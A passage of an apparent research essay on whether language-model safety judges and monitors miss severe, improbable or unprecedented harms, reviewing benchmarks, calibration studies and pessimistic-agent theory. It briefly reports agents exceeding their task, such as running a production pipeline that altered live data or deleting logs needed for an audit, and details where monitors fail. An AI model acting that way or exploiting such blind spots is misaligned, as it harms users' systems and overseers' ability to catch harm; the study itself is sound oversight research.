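The crashes were likely by that point, because the cars were about to hit each other. In one scene, a van was crossing the car's path, and it vanished from Vista's simulation. More often, the simulated car left its intended path, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. The researchers attribute these failures to the usual driving datasets, in which even dangerous moments almost always end safely because the driver reacted in time. Their own model, which they trained on crash videos as well as routine driving, generated a collision in 86% of the scenes. It also generated one in 8% of similar clips where no crash followed, a modest increase over the 2% for Vista and GEM.

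The bias also affected decisions. In a test of just six trials with a real van and a pedestrian dummy, a program used each model's simulations to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had started to cross, the program chose to brake every time with the new model's simulations, but only 30% of the time with Vista's.

A model doesn't always need examples of failure to simulate it. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) fine-tuned a robot's world model only on successful demonstrations, and the model still produced realistic failures, such as an arm that stopped short of its target. Language models, unlike video models, have also been trained on a great deal of text about disasters. The driving results are probably most relevant to a judge that a developer fine-tunes on the records of working agents, where nearly every run ends well.

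### Eight links at 90% each

An indirect harm gives a simulation more chances to go wrong. If a harm follows from an action through eight causal links, and the judge finds each link with probability 0.9, it finds the whole chain with probability

$$0.9^8\approx 0.43.$$

This judge would score 90% on a test of individual links. To find the whole chain 95% of the time, it would have to find each link 99.4% of the time.

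The calculation assumes that the judge's failures are independent, and it can underestimate or overestimate the judge's accuracy. If the judge misses links only because it knows nothing about certain fields, it might find all eight links in 90% of cases and none in the rest. But accuracy may also drop suddenly as chains get longer. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, gave language agents tasks in which the true state of the world was known at every step. In some settings an extra step made almost no difference, but near a critical point it caused performance to collapse. The agents lost track of the state before they started choosing invalid actions. A judge's accuracy on seven-link chains may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on eight-link ones.

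An important objection is that many chains can lead to the same disaster, so a judge that misses one may still predict the outcome. If five separate eight-link chains lead to it and the judge has a 43% chance of finding each, it will find at least one of them 94% of the time. At Buncefield, a judge could have flagged the danger without predicting that the level gauge would fail, because finding any route to an overfilled tank would have been enough.

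The objection is weaker when the chains have a link in common. If all five chains pass through a link that the judge finds only 20% of the time, it can't find the disaster more often than that. Buncefield is again an example. The industry and the authorities overlooked the last link, from spilled petrol to a powerful explosion, and every chain that ran through an overfilled tank shared that link.

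Finding one chain also isn't enough to estimate the risk. If five equally likely chains account for all of the danger and the judge finds only one, its estimate of the probability will be about a fifth of the true value. The judge might then approve the action even though it had identified the disaster as possible.

### How Sun and colleagues search for indirect harm

In the hindsight simulations of Liang and colleagues, the outcome was usually one step from the action. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, tried to find harms that are further away. Their simulator traces how advice from a language model might affect society over days, months and years, and it produces written feedback instead of a numerical score. It works as follows:

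1. A language model answers a user's request.
2. A second model, which can be the same one, lists events that could follow if someone acted on the answer. It labels each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and also estimates how soon the event would happen.
3. The model then lists what could follow from those events, and continues one level at a time. This is a breadth-first search, which covers all the near consequences before it moves on to more distant ones.
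4. The search stops at a maximum depth, or earlier if every event at the current level has a low likelihood.
5. The simulator ranks the events by likelihood and severity and keeps a fixed number of them.
6. For each remaining event, a model identifies the groups of people it would affect and describes their likely concerns.
7. The first model rewrites its answer in light of this feedback.

Developers can repeat the process, or train the first model to prefer the rewritten answers so that it no longer needs the simulator.

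An improbable disaster can drop out of this search at several points. Suppose a bank asks for help announcing how it values its bonds, and the announcement might lead a large depositor to withdraw their money and start a bank run. The second model might never list the withdrawal, because it is prompted to list plausible events. If it does list the withdrawal but gives every event at that level a low likelihood, the search ends there. The withdrawal stays on the list as a minor event, and the bank run is never listed.

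Even if the search reaches the bank run, the ranking may remove it. Suppose the ranking multiplies the likelihood and severity labels, counting low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3. A bank run with low likelihood and high severity scores 3, while a critical newspaper article with medium likelihood and medium severity scores 4. Yet the bank run could easily have the higher expected harm. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a harm of 100,000 is an expected harm of 100, while an even chance of a harm of 10 is an expected harm of only 5. The labels are too coarse to capture this difference, because "low" likelihood covers both one in ten and one in a million, and "high" severity covers both a product recall and a war.

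The labels can also cause overreaction. Each likelihood label assumes that the earlier events in the chain have already happened. A chain of eight events, each with a 50% chance, might get the label "medium" at every step, although the whole chain has only a 1 in 256 chance of occurring. The simulator could then warn people about a far-fetched outcome while leaving out a more probable disaster that starts with one unlikely event.

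The computation required makes it hard to keep unlikely branches. If each event has five possible successors, the eighth level alone contains 390,625 events. Sun and colleagues suggest saving computation by pruning unlikely branches early, which would discard improbable disasters even sooner. They acknowledge that the simulator doesn't model the uncertainty in how events unfold.

### Results on indirect harm and emissions cheating

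To test whether models notice indirect harm, Sun and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100 prompts on subjects such as education, work and relationships. The prompts contain nothing openly harmful but could lead to harm if someone acted on the answer. A language model then drafted the possible long-term consequences of each prompt. Human annotators checked whether the reasoning led to a harm that common sense would recognise, then assigned the final labels.

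Sun and colleagues report that simulation improved the classification of these prompts by over 20%. This is good evidence that asking a model to work through consequences helps it find harms it would otherwise overlook. But their method of creating the prompts favours harms that a language model can foresee and that a person finds obvious once pointed out. It would probably have excluded an improbable disaster at the end of a long causal chain.

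They also compared the rewritten answers with those from three other methods, including step-by-step reasoning and a debate between several models, and used GPT-4o to pick the better answer. With an "uncensored" version of the open model Vicuna, the simulator's answers won 92% to 95% of comparisons on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. On WildGuardMix, where long stories can disguise the harmful request, they won only 52% to 61%. These benchmarks mostly contain deliberate misuse, so the wins mean that the simulator helped the model respond more safely to bad requests. They provide little evidence about its ability to follow long chains.

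A second version of the search supports this reading. It followed a single line of events until it reached an unlikely one, then went back and continued from the most likely event. Although this version abandoned improbable lines even faster, all nine of its win rates were within 4 percentage points of the original's. The two searches may find the same rare harms, but it seems more likely that the benchmarks contain few harms that depend on improbable events.

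Sun and colleagues also tried the simulator on a real case. Volkswagen had sold cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The researchers wrote a request from an engineer who wanted help with such software, and left out the year and all names so that the model wouldn't recall the scandal. The first answer explained how to build the software. The simulator predicted an official investigation and a public outcry, and the revised answer strongly advised against building it.

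Removing the names was sensible but probably not enough, because the request still described the method that made the scandal famous. The simulator ran on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model whose training data almost certainly included accounts of it. The case is better evidence that a simulator can recognise a precedent with the names removed. That is useful, because many industrial accidents had precedents that the people in charge didn't know about.

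The researchers also sorted the mistakes they found in the simulated sequences of events. Causal inconsistency accounted for 71.6%, faulty logic for 16.2%, timing errors for 5.4%, factual errors for 1.4%, and other kinds of mistakes for the remaining 5.4%.

These percentages are shares of the mistakes, so they don't measure how often the simulator goes wrong. The sample also seems small, since the percentages fit a total of 74 mistakes, with only one of them factual. Still, we would expect this pattern from a model that gets individual facts right but makes mistakes when connecting them.

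### SafePred predicts the distant harm in one step

Chen and colleagues designed SafePred to avoid long simulations. They consider multi-step rollouts unreliable for an agent that uses a computer, because the screen can change or an attacker can interfere at any point. SafePred uses a single prompt to have a language model predict the immediate change on the screen, describe the action's long-term effects and compare both with written safety policies. If the risk is too high, SafePred blocks the action and advises the agent on what to do instead.

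This design doesn't multiply the errors of eight separate predictions, but the model has to get from the action to the distant harm in one step. It can do so easily when the connection is well known. In one of the paper's examples, an agent upgrades a computer's main version of Python to get a project running and breaks other software that depends on the old version. In another, an agent clears logs that a later audit will need, much like the agent on the full server.

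Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on 44 tasks with long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text or writing insecure code. A language model judged whether the agent had followed the safety policies and whether it had finished the task. Converted from percentages to numbers of tasks, the main results are:

| Protection | Followed policies | Finished task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 10 |
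| General safety prompt | 44 | 1 |
| HarmonyGuard, which checks only the current state | 41 | 3 |
| SafePred | 44 | 11 |

The paper gives SafePred's success rate on these tasks as 35.0%, but no whole number out of 44 produces that figure. It matches the rate for all 100 tasks in the benchmark, so it may be a copying error. SafePred's agent finished 35 tasks overall, including 24 of the 56 short-term ones, which leaves 11 of the 44 long-term ones.

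SafePred prevented three violations and finished one more task than an agent with no protection. When the researchers removed the long-term prediction, compliance fell back to about 93%, so that part of the prompt seems to matter. But three tasks are weak evidence, and a general safety prompt prevented the same number of violations, though the agent then finished almost no tasks. The risks were also common, with many precedents. Chen and colleagues themselves say existing benchmarks rarely include delayed or cumulative harm.

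SafePred did much worse when Lin and colleagues tested it on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps. It flagged 37.0% of the unsafe runs and 44.4% of the safe ones, so its warnings didn't help identify the dangerous runs. It intervened before the first hazardous action in 25.8% of unsafe runs. Lin and colleagues' own competing system, DreamGuard, flagged 96.3% of the unsafe runs after training on other examples from the same benchmark. That advantage makes the comparison unfair, but it doesn't explain why SafePred flagged safe runs more often than unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues found that SafePred's performance is limited by its written policies and the model's reasoning, so those policies may have been a poor fit for the benchmark.

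### The chance that the causal model is wrong

A simulation can report a very low probability because the disaster is improbable or because the simulation left something out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated risk is really the risk on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. Let $f$ be the chance that the argument is flawed, $r_{\text{sound}}$ the risk of catastrophe if it is sound and $r_{\text{flawed}}$ the risk if it is not. The overall risk is then

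$$R=(1-f)\,r_{\text{sound}}+f\,r_{\text{flawed}}.$$

Suppose a judge reports a 1-in-a-million risk of catastrophe. There is a 1% chance that its causal model is wrong, and in that case the risk is 1 in 1,000. Then

$$R=0.99\times 10^{-6}+0.01\times 10^{-3}\approx 11\times 10^{-6}.$$

The total is about 11 in a million. More than 90% of it comes from the possibility that the causal model is wrong, so lowering the simulation's estimate from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. If the argument behind that estimate had the same chance of being flawed, the total would still be 10 in a million.

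The more severe the harm, the more the judge's verdict depends on having the right causal model, so the correction matters most for severe harms. Suppose the possible harm is 100,000 and the judge again approves anything with an expected harm below 0.5. At the reported probability of 1 in a million, the expected harm is 0.1 and the judge approves. At the corrected 11 in a million, it is 1.1 and the judge should have blocked the action. For a harm of 10 with a probability of 4%, the same correction changes the expected harm by only about 1%.

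A 1% chance of error is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and most retractions are for honest mistakes. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider that put the risk of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the 2-in-a-billion bound. A judge that finds only 43% of eight-link chains is far less reliable than such an argument.

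Experts can make this kind of mistake about a system they understand well. In 1954, the designers of the American nuclear test Castle Bravo expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They knew the relevant physics, but their model left out lithium-7, which supplied much of the unexpected energy. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

When a reported probability is close to zero and the argument behind it contains an error, the true risk could be much higher than the reported figure but only slightly lower. For ordinary probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept that an error could just as well mean the true risk is lower.

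The choice of numbers is a more serious problem. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post, criticises arguments that give implausible claims a probability such as 1% without substantial new evidence and then rely on the enormous stakes. The 1% and the 1 in 1,000 in the example are open to this criticism. If the risk under a wrong causal model were also 1 in a million, the total would stay at 1 in a million. A developer who used the same invented figures for every action would add 10 in a million to each, and a judge weighing a harm of 100,000 would then block every action, including those unconnected to the disaster. Ord and colleagues answer a version of this worry with the example of dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for this to destroy the world, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. A judge's correction should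 therefore depend on whether the action has some plausible route to the harm.

A second, independent argument can reduce the problem. If two causal models each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and both estimate the risk at 1 in a million, the total falls from 11 to about 1.1 in a million. But two language models trained on much the same text may well miss the same link, and if they always fail together, the second doesn't lower the total.

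Ord and colleagues also recommend checking whether a risk estimate correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. A developer could compare a judge's predictions of minor outages after server updates with maintenance records. If those predictions are wrong, there is little reason to trust the judge's estimate of a 1 in a million chance of losing all the data. Accurate predictions would make that estimate more credible, though a catastrophe may still have a cause that no minor outage shares.

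## Whether measured errors rise with severity

A direct test would give a consequence judge many harmful actions and count its misses at each level of severity. No published evaluation appears to report that count for a judge that must predict outcomes. A few evaluations come close, and others test parts of the argument, such as whether models forecast unlikely events well or notice harm before it becomes obvious.

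### Sixteen judges and a ten-point scale

The closest test is *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Apollo had a language model add a failure, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion, to each of a set of real sessions in which agents wrote software. Sixteen language models then scored 2,904 of these sessions from 1, for no issue, to 10, for catastrophic and irreversible harm to an organisation. Each session's reference score came from a more elaborate process that used several models, which were told what the failure was. The researchers refined this process until it matched their own judgment in 99 cases out of 100.

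The best judges ranked the sessions well, and Claude Opus 4.8's scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference. But Apollo reports the errors as correlations and average sizes, with no miss rate for each level of severity. Only 45 sessions had a reference score of 10, because catastrophic failures are hard to add plausibly. Even a judge that caught all 45 could have a true miss rate of up to about 6% on such sessions.

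Apollo's descriptions of individual judges give some support to the blind-spot argument. Gemini 3.5 Flash consistently scored moderate and severe failures too low. In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which changed live data in ways that were hard to reverse. The reference score for this session was 8, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it a 2, partly because the pipeline had finished without errors. Opus 4.8 gave it a 5, and GPT-5.5 a 7. Other judges overstated severity. When an agent saved a website token that was public by design, the reference score was 2, but GPT-5.4 Nano gave it an 8.

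On this scale, an error on a 10 can only be too low and an error on a 1 can only be too high, so even a judge that is equally unreliable at every level will seem to underestimate the worst cases. This matters only when the score falls below the level at which someone acts. If a developer reviews every session that scores 7 or more, they will still catch a 10 that the judge scores as an 8, but they will miss the production pipeline case, which Opus 4.8 scored as a 5.

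The judges also read each session to the end and knew which kind of failure to look for, so the test didn't require foresight.

### Explicit and implicit harm

Two evaluations that use human labels or graphic texts suggest that judges overrate the severity of the harm they detect. In *DART* (2026), a language model judged whether further training had made another model's explanations more harmful. It missed 20 of the 102 cases that human annotators identified, typically because the harm was implicit, as in a matter-of-fact discussion that treated an offensive premise as normal. But when the judge and the annotators disagreed about severity, the judge most often chose "severe" where the annotators had chosen "moderate". The results don't show whether the harms it missed were the severe ones.

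*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) ranked legal texts by severity and tested whether language models were too cautious to summarise them. The excess caution was concentrated in roughly the 100 most severe texts. But the ranking gave the most weight to explicit and graphic detail, so the result concerns texts that sound terrible, not ones that sound mundane, such as a maintenance script with a renamed variable.

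Models can also reliably find explicit harm. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), three models often recognised more than 85% to 95% of harmful sentences when shown one sentence at a time.

How often a judge raises an alarm depends heavily on the model, so it would be wrong to say that language models in general overreact or underreact. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless content and missed 54% of harmful content. In *UDHRBench* (2026), where models judged whether answers respected human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, and ChatGPT did the opposite.

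### Forecasts of 5% and risks of 1 in 10,000

Forecasting tests are closer to a consequence judge's task, because the model must give a probability before anyone knows the outcome. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested twelve models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with summaries of recent news. The models were fairly well calibrated on events to which they gave less than a 10% chance, but overconfident about events they rated as likely. GPT-4.1, for instance, was close to perfectly calibrated until its forecasts reached about 70%.

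*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) found worse calibration at low probabilities. Five models answered 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi without access to news. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best calibrated, but it gave 36 events an average probability of about 5%, and seven of them (19%) happened. Qwen3-235B gave 73 events an average probability of about 4%, and 36% of them happened. If a judge made Opus 4.5's error about an action with a possible harm of 8, it would predict an expected harm of about 0.4 instead of about 1.6, and would approve the action under the threshold of 0.5 used earlier. Lu's models could read the news, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

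Nel's figures for confident forecasts are harder to trust. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was yes. GPT-5.2 gave a figure above 50% for all but one of the 300 questions, but with an accuracy of 65%, it must have answered no to many of them. The figures were probably its confidence in its own answer, whether yes or no. That would explain why GPT-5.2 is wrong in 28% of its most confident forecasts in one part of the paper but right in only 34% in another. This problem is less likely to affect the low forecasts, since a model is unlikely to choose an answer and then give it a 5% chance.

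Even perfect calibration at 5% would be little evidence of accuracy at 1 in 10,000. Suppose a model gives each of 300 events a probability of 1 in 10,000, but the true probability is 1 in 1,000. There is a 74% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the forecasts look accurate. It would take about 30,000 such forecasts, with none of the events happening, to show with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than 1 in 10,000. A calibration chart would also hide the error, because it usually groups all forecasts from 0 to 10% together.

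The Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy, doesn't help because it barely changes when a judge underestimates a small probability. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% for an event with a true probability of 60% worsens the expected score by 0.01. A forecast of 1 in 10,000 for an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 worsens it by less than a millionth. But if the event would cause a harm of 1,000, the second error lowers the judge's estimate of expected harm from 1 to 0.1, and the judge approves an action it should have blocked.

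By late 2026, language models performed well on ordinary questions, but this does not show how well they perform on rare ones. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eleven models forecast events in the strategy game Freeciv, in which computer-controlled civilisations trade, expand and fight. GLM-5.3 forecast quantities such as a civilisation's population or treasury about as well as a reference system that had a manual of the game's rules and patterns from 447 other games. Overall scores on the benchmark correlated with scores on real forecasting leaderboards.

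The gap between expert forecasters and OpenAI's o3 may be much smaller than Lu's paper suggests. Lu reports a score of 0.0225 for paid experts and 0.1352 for o3, where lower is better, but the experts' figure is a median across questions, while o3's seems to be a mean. The experts' mean was 0.1573, on a smaller set of questions.

### Unfamiliar style and events

If unfamiliarity causes misses, a judge should miss more harmful texts when their style changes but the harm stays the same. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Know Thy Judge* with four safety judges and 100 model responses, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote the responses in other styles, and human annotators gave the rewrites almost exactly the same labels as the originals.

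| Judge | Misses, original | Misses, storytelling style |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% |

Since the harm stayed the same, severity can't explain the change. The storytelling style may have been less like the judges' training data, or it may have made harmful content sound like fiction. LLaMA Guard changed in the other direction, raising more false alarms. Turning the responses into bullet points slightly improved all four judges. HarmBench's increase amounts to 12 extra misses out of 50 harmful responses.

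New events are also unfamiliar to models. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six models for probabilities on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, again without news. On the newer questions, the four Claude models did only slightly better than a forecaster who gives every question the same base rate. An Opus model was worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones on the newer questions than on the older ones, but its calibration was, if anything, better. The comparison is imperfect because the newer questions started in July 2025, before the estimated training cutoffs of three of the Claude models.

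This fits the finding that predictions move towards a constant when inputs are unfamiliar. This hedging does little damage to calibration if the base rate of harm is the same for familiar and unfamiliar actions, but it may be higher for unfamiliar ones.

The models' errors also became more alike on the newer questions. The average correlation between two models' errors rose from 0.42 to 0.62, and among the Claude models from 0.53 to 0.75. Apollo Research found correlations of up to 0.78 between the errors of Claude judges, and its best combinations of judges mixed models from different companies. But a mix of judges can share blind spots too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on 6,642 model responses. Each judge's accuracy fell sharply on responses that the other three all got wrong. For three of the judges, it fell from 51–59% to 17–30%. On some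 topics, the judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong.

The audit also found that accuracy varied with the subject of the request and with the model that wrote the response. It can't give an overall miss rate, because people labelled only responses that a first judge had flagged. Its five-point scale records how fully a model complied with a harmful request, whether or not the instructions would have worked, so it doesn't measure severity.

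### Judging before the harm is explicit

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests foresight more directly. It contains 1,000 short courses of action, arranged in pairs. In each pair, one is ethical and the other ends in an unethical act. The judge sees only the steps before that act, and each step looks defensible by itself. In one case, a university publishes its admissions criteria, revises how much each counts and discusses which applicants suit which staff. Together, these steps prepare the university to choose students in advance.

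The main measure, F1, combines the share of unethical cases that a judge catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A judge that flags every case gets 0.667, the same score as the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. People averaged 0.907, a figure that excludes annotators who scored below 0.3. GPT-5.4 scored 0.815, compared with 0.970 on an older benchmark about insider trading. Three models built to detect unsafe content scored between 0.175 and 0.261.

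The miss rates explain these scores. The second column is the share of warnings that would be correct if 8% of cases were unethical. The 8% is based on how often real users make malicious requests.

| Judge | Unethical cases missed | Warnings that would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 100% |
| Gemma3-27B | 14% | 35% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27% | 89% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 52% | 88% |
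| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 90% |

GPT-5.4 almost never raised a false alarm but missed nearly a third of the unethical cases. Qwen3-30B-A3B missed almost twice as many cases when it reasoned before answering. According to GPT-5-mini's classification of their reasoning, the Qwen3 models most often missed cases because they accepted anything that looked like an official procedure, or because they examined each step separately and overlooked the pattern. Judges in general did worse as the individual steps looked more innocent.

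This is probably the best evidence here for the blind-spot argument, because it shows that judges miss many harms that develop through ordinary-looking steps. But it doesn't show whether they miss more as severity rises. The benchmark counts a rigged admissions process the same as a much worse plan, and it doesn't break down results by size of harm. Its cases also involve a hidden unethical aim, whereas nobody at Kyoto University meant any harm.

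### Overreaction in a strategy game

The best evidence against the blind-spot argument comes from another part of the Freeciv benchmark. Li and colleagues saved a game, changed one thing in it, such as a civilisation's treasury or its attitude to a neighbour, and let the game continue with and without the change. They then compared the true effect of the change, $d$, with the effect that a model predicted, $\hat d$:

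$$C=1-\frac{\sum|\hat d-d|}{\sum|d|}.$$

A perfect prediction scores 1 and a prediction of no effect scores 0. If a change adds 10 units of gold and the model predicts 25, the error is 15 and the score is −0.5, which is worse than predicting no effect even though the model got the direction right.

In the main setting, all eleven models scored below 0, and nine scored below −0.3. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08, while the reference system with the manual scored 0.13. Most models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance, but their main error was overestimating the size of the effects. When they got the direction right, 17% to 35% of their predictions were more than twice the true effect. On average, they also changed their forecasts about as much after placebo changes, which had little or no relevance, as after real ones.

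A consequence judge with this habit would raise false alarms about harmless actions, and these can cause harm themselves. In a later experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol advised a civilisation to raise taxes and build defences against a threat that never came, which slowed its research. In another game, the player had treated a possible loss as certain. Opus 5 corrected this and recommended spending the remaining gold on one well-protected defender, which saved two cities.

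Overreaction doesn't rule out blind spots, though. A model that exaggerates every effect also exaggerates benefits, so a judge that weighs benefits against harms could approve too much. The models also had information about what had been changed, which may have primed them to predict an effect. That priming is less likely when a judge reads one routine command among hundreds.

More importantly, the score uses the median of each forecast, the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. A 1-in-10,000 chance that a change destroys a civilisation does not affect the median. If a model overestimated every typical effect and ignored every catastrophe, its score would reflect only the overestimates.

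### Harms that a test's author can't imagine

Language models helped write several of these tests. GPT-5-mini wrote the courses of action in *PreAct-Bench*, which acknowledges that this may make the cases unlike real ones. Language models also inserted the failures in Apollo Research's test and wrote the indirect-harm prompts that Sun and colleagues used.

A test of this kind can reveal that a judge misses harms. Writing a case that ends in disaster is easier than predicting the disaster, because the author can start with the outcome and work back to an innocent first step. GPT-5.4's misses are genuine even though a smaller model from the same company wrote the cases. But a good score can't show that a judge has no blind spots, because the test leaves out any harm the author didn't imagine, and a judge trained on similar text will probably miss it too.

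Let $q$ be the share of real harm that comes from causes the author can't imagine. If the judge misses a share $m_{\text{in}}$ of the harm that the author can imagine and $m_{\text{out}}$ of the rest, it misses

$$(1-q)\,m_{\text{in}}+q\,m_{\text{out}}$$

of the total. The test measures only $m_{\text{in}}$. If that is 2%, but $q$ is 30% and the judge misses 90% of the harm from unimagined causes, it misses about 28% of the total. Adding a million more cases by the same author would make the estimate of 2% more precise and leave the 28% unchanged.

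Checks for realism can make this worse. Apollo filtered out sessions that didn't read as plausible. That is sensible when a model has botched the editing, but many real disasters seem implausible until they happen. An invented case in which renaming a variable leads to the loss of 34 million files might not have passed such a filter.

Human authors have the same limitation, as the safety reports for Toulouse and Buncefield show, but accidents can happen even if no one has imagined them.

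### A test on accidents after the training cutoff

Researchers could therefore test judges on real accidents that happened after the judges' training ended, so that no judge has read about them. One way to do it would be:

1. Collect investigated accidents from several fields, such as computing, industry and medicine, and include many minor ones.
2. Describe each action using only documents from before the accident. Someone who doesn't know the outcome should choose the details, since an investigator would naturally pick out the faulty switch.
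3. Match each accident with similar actions that ended well. For a failed software update, these could be other updates by the same team.
4. Have each judge, without internet access, predict the harm of every action.
5. Have people rate the severity of each accident from what actually happened. Other people, who don't know the severity, should search the earlier record for precedents.

One suitable severity scale comes from the World Health Organization and runs from no harm to death. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used it to rate how much mistaken medical decisions could harm a patient.

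The harmless cases show whether a judge catches accidents only by flagging everything. Researchers can also use them to check calibration if they correct for how rare accidents are. If one update in 10,001 causes an accident and the test includes ten harmless updates for each harmful one, each harmless update should count 1,000 times as much as each harmful one. Otherwise accidents would be overrepresented, which is also the problem with judging forecasts only by the disasters.

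Human experts should see the same descriptions as the judge. If the experts can tell the accident from its harmless matches and the judge can't, the error is the judge's. If the experts can't either, the description may lack the necessary information, and the judge's miss is not evidence of a blind spot.

The researchers would then report misses by severity and separately by novelty. An invented result with 100 minor and 100 severe accidents shows why they need both:

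| | Misses, with precedent | Misses, without precedent | All misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor accidents | 8 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 16% |
| Severe accidents | 2 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 34% |

Suppose a judge misses severe accidents about twice as often as minor ones, but misses 10% of accidents with a precedent and 40% of those without one, whatever their severity. The blind-spot argument would then be right that the judge misses severe harms more often, but only because fewer of them have precedents. If the miss rate still rose with severity among accidents with precedents, something other than novelty would have to be the cause, such as longer causal chains. Researchers could check this by also recording the number of causal steps in each accident.

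A test would need about 90 accidents of each severity to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 16% and 34%. That many severe accidents would be hard to find after a recent training cutoff, since the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's study of reactive chemicals found only 48 fatal incidents in 21 years. Combining accidents from several fields would help, as would testing older models. Qwen2.5's training data end around October 2023, so by October 2026 there were about three years of accidents it couldn't have read about. But an older, weaker model may have different blind spots from the latest judges, and past accidents can't include a harm worse than any that has happened.

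## Making unfamiliarity count against an action

A judge that treats a lack of precedent as a reason for caution could block a disastrous action even if it didn't foresee the disaster. It would only have to notice that the action is new, which may be easier than predicting its effects. Researchers have studied two forms of this idea mathematically. In one, an agent values each plan by the worst result that any plausible world model predicts. In the other, a learner asks for help when a case is unlike the ones it has already asked about. Both rely on deferral, which means passing the decision to a human or another trusted authority.

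### Acting on the worst plausible world model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that keeps many world models at once and assigns each a degree of belief, which it updates as it observes the world. Before acting, it collects the most believable models until together they hold more than a share $\beta$ of its total belief. Call this set $\mathcal M^\beta$. The agent then chooses the plan $\pi$ whose worst predicted value within the set is highest:

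$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V_\nu^{\pi}.$$

Here $V_\nu^\pi$ is the plan's expected reward under world model $\nu$. The agent can also defer to a mentor (a human or a program known to be safe), who then picks the action. It defers when the mentor seems likely to get much more reward than the cautious plan would, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

The agent on the full server might have three world models. The numbers in this example are invented, and they measure harm, whereas Cohen and Hutter use a reward between 0 and 1.

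| World model | Belief | Harm of deleting the logs | Harm of compressing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the old logs | 90% | 0 | 5 |
| An auditor needs them | 8% | 4 | 5 |
| The path variable is empty | 2% | 1,000 | 5 |

With $\beta=99\%$, the set contains all three models, so the agent compresses the logs. With $\beta=95\%$, the set contains only the top two, so the worst predicted harm of deletion is 4 and the agent deletes the logs. A judge that averaged over all three models would predict a harm of about 20 for deletion and choose compression. A pessimist that leaves out the model predicting catastrophe can therefore be less careful than a judge that averages.

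*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives a cautious way for a consequence judge to estimate harm. The method keeps a set of plausible theories and takes the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. The paper proves that the true theory stays in the set with high probability, and when it does, the estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. For 95% confidence, the cut-off for keeping a theory must be below 5% of the true theory's prior probability. If that prior was 1 in 1,000, the cut-off must be below 1 in 20,000. In practice, nobody knows the true theory's prior probability.

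### The guarantee about unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter prove that for any event in a very broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. The proof works as follows:

1. Take an event $E$ that has never happened, such as an agent erasing a university's research files.
2. Imagine a twin of the real world that is identical until $E$ happens, after which all rewards are zero forever.
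3. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, both worlds predict the same observations. No evidence can count against the twin without counting equally against the true model.
4. If $\beta$ is high enough, the twin therefore stays in the agent's set.
5. Any action that would cause $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks something else, or defers if every option has a value of zero.

If $w_E$ is the agent's initial belief in the twin, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

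$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

If $w_E$ is 1 in a million, keeping this probability below 1% requires a $\beta$ of 99.999999%. A long initial period in which the mentor takes every action would help, because it raises the agent's belief in the true world and its twin.

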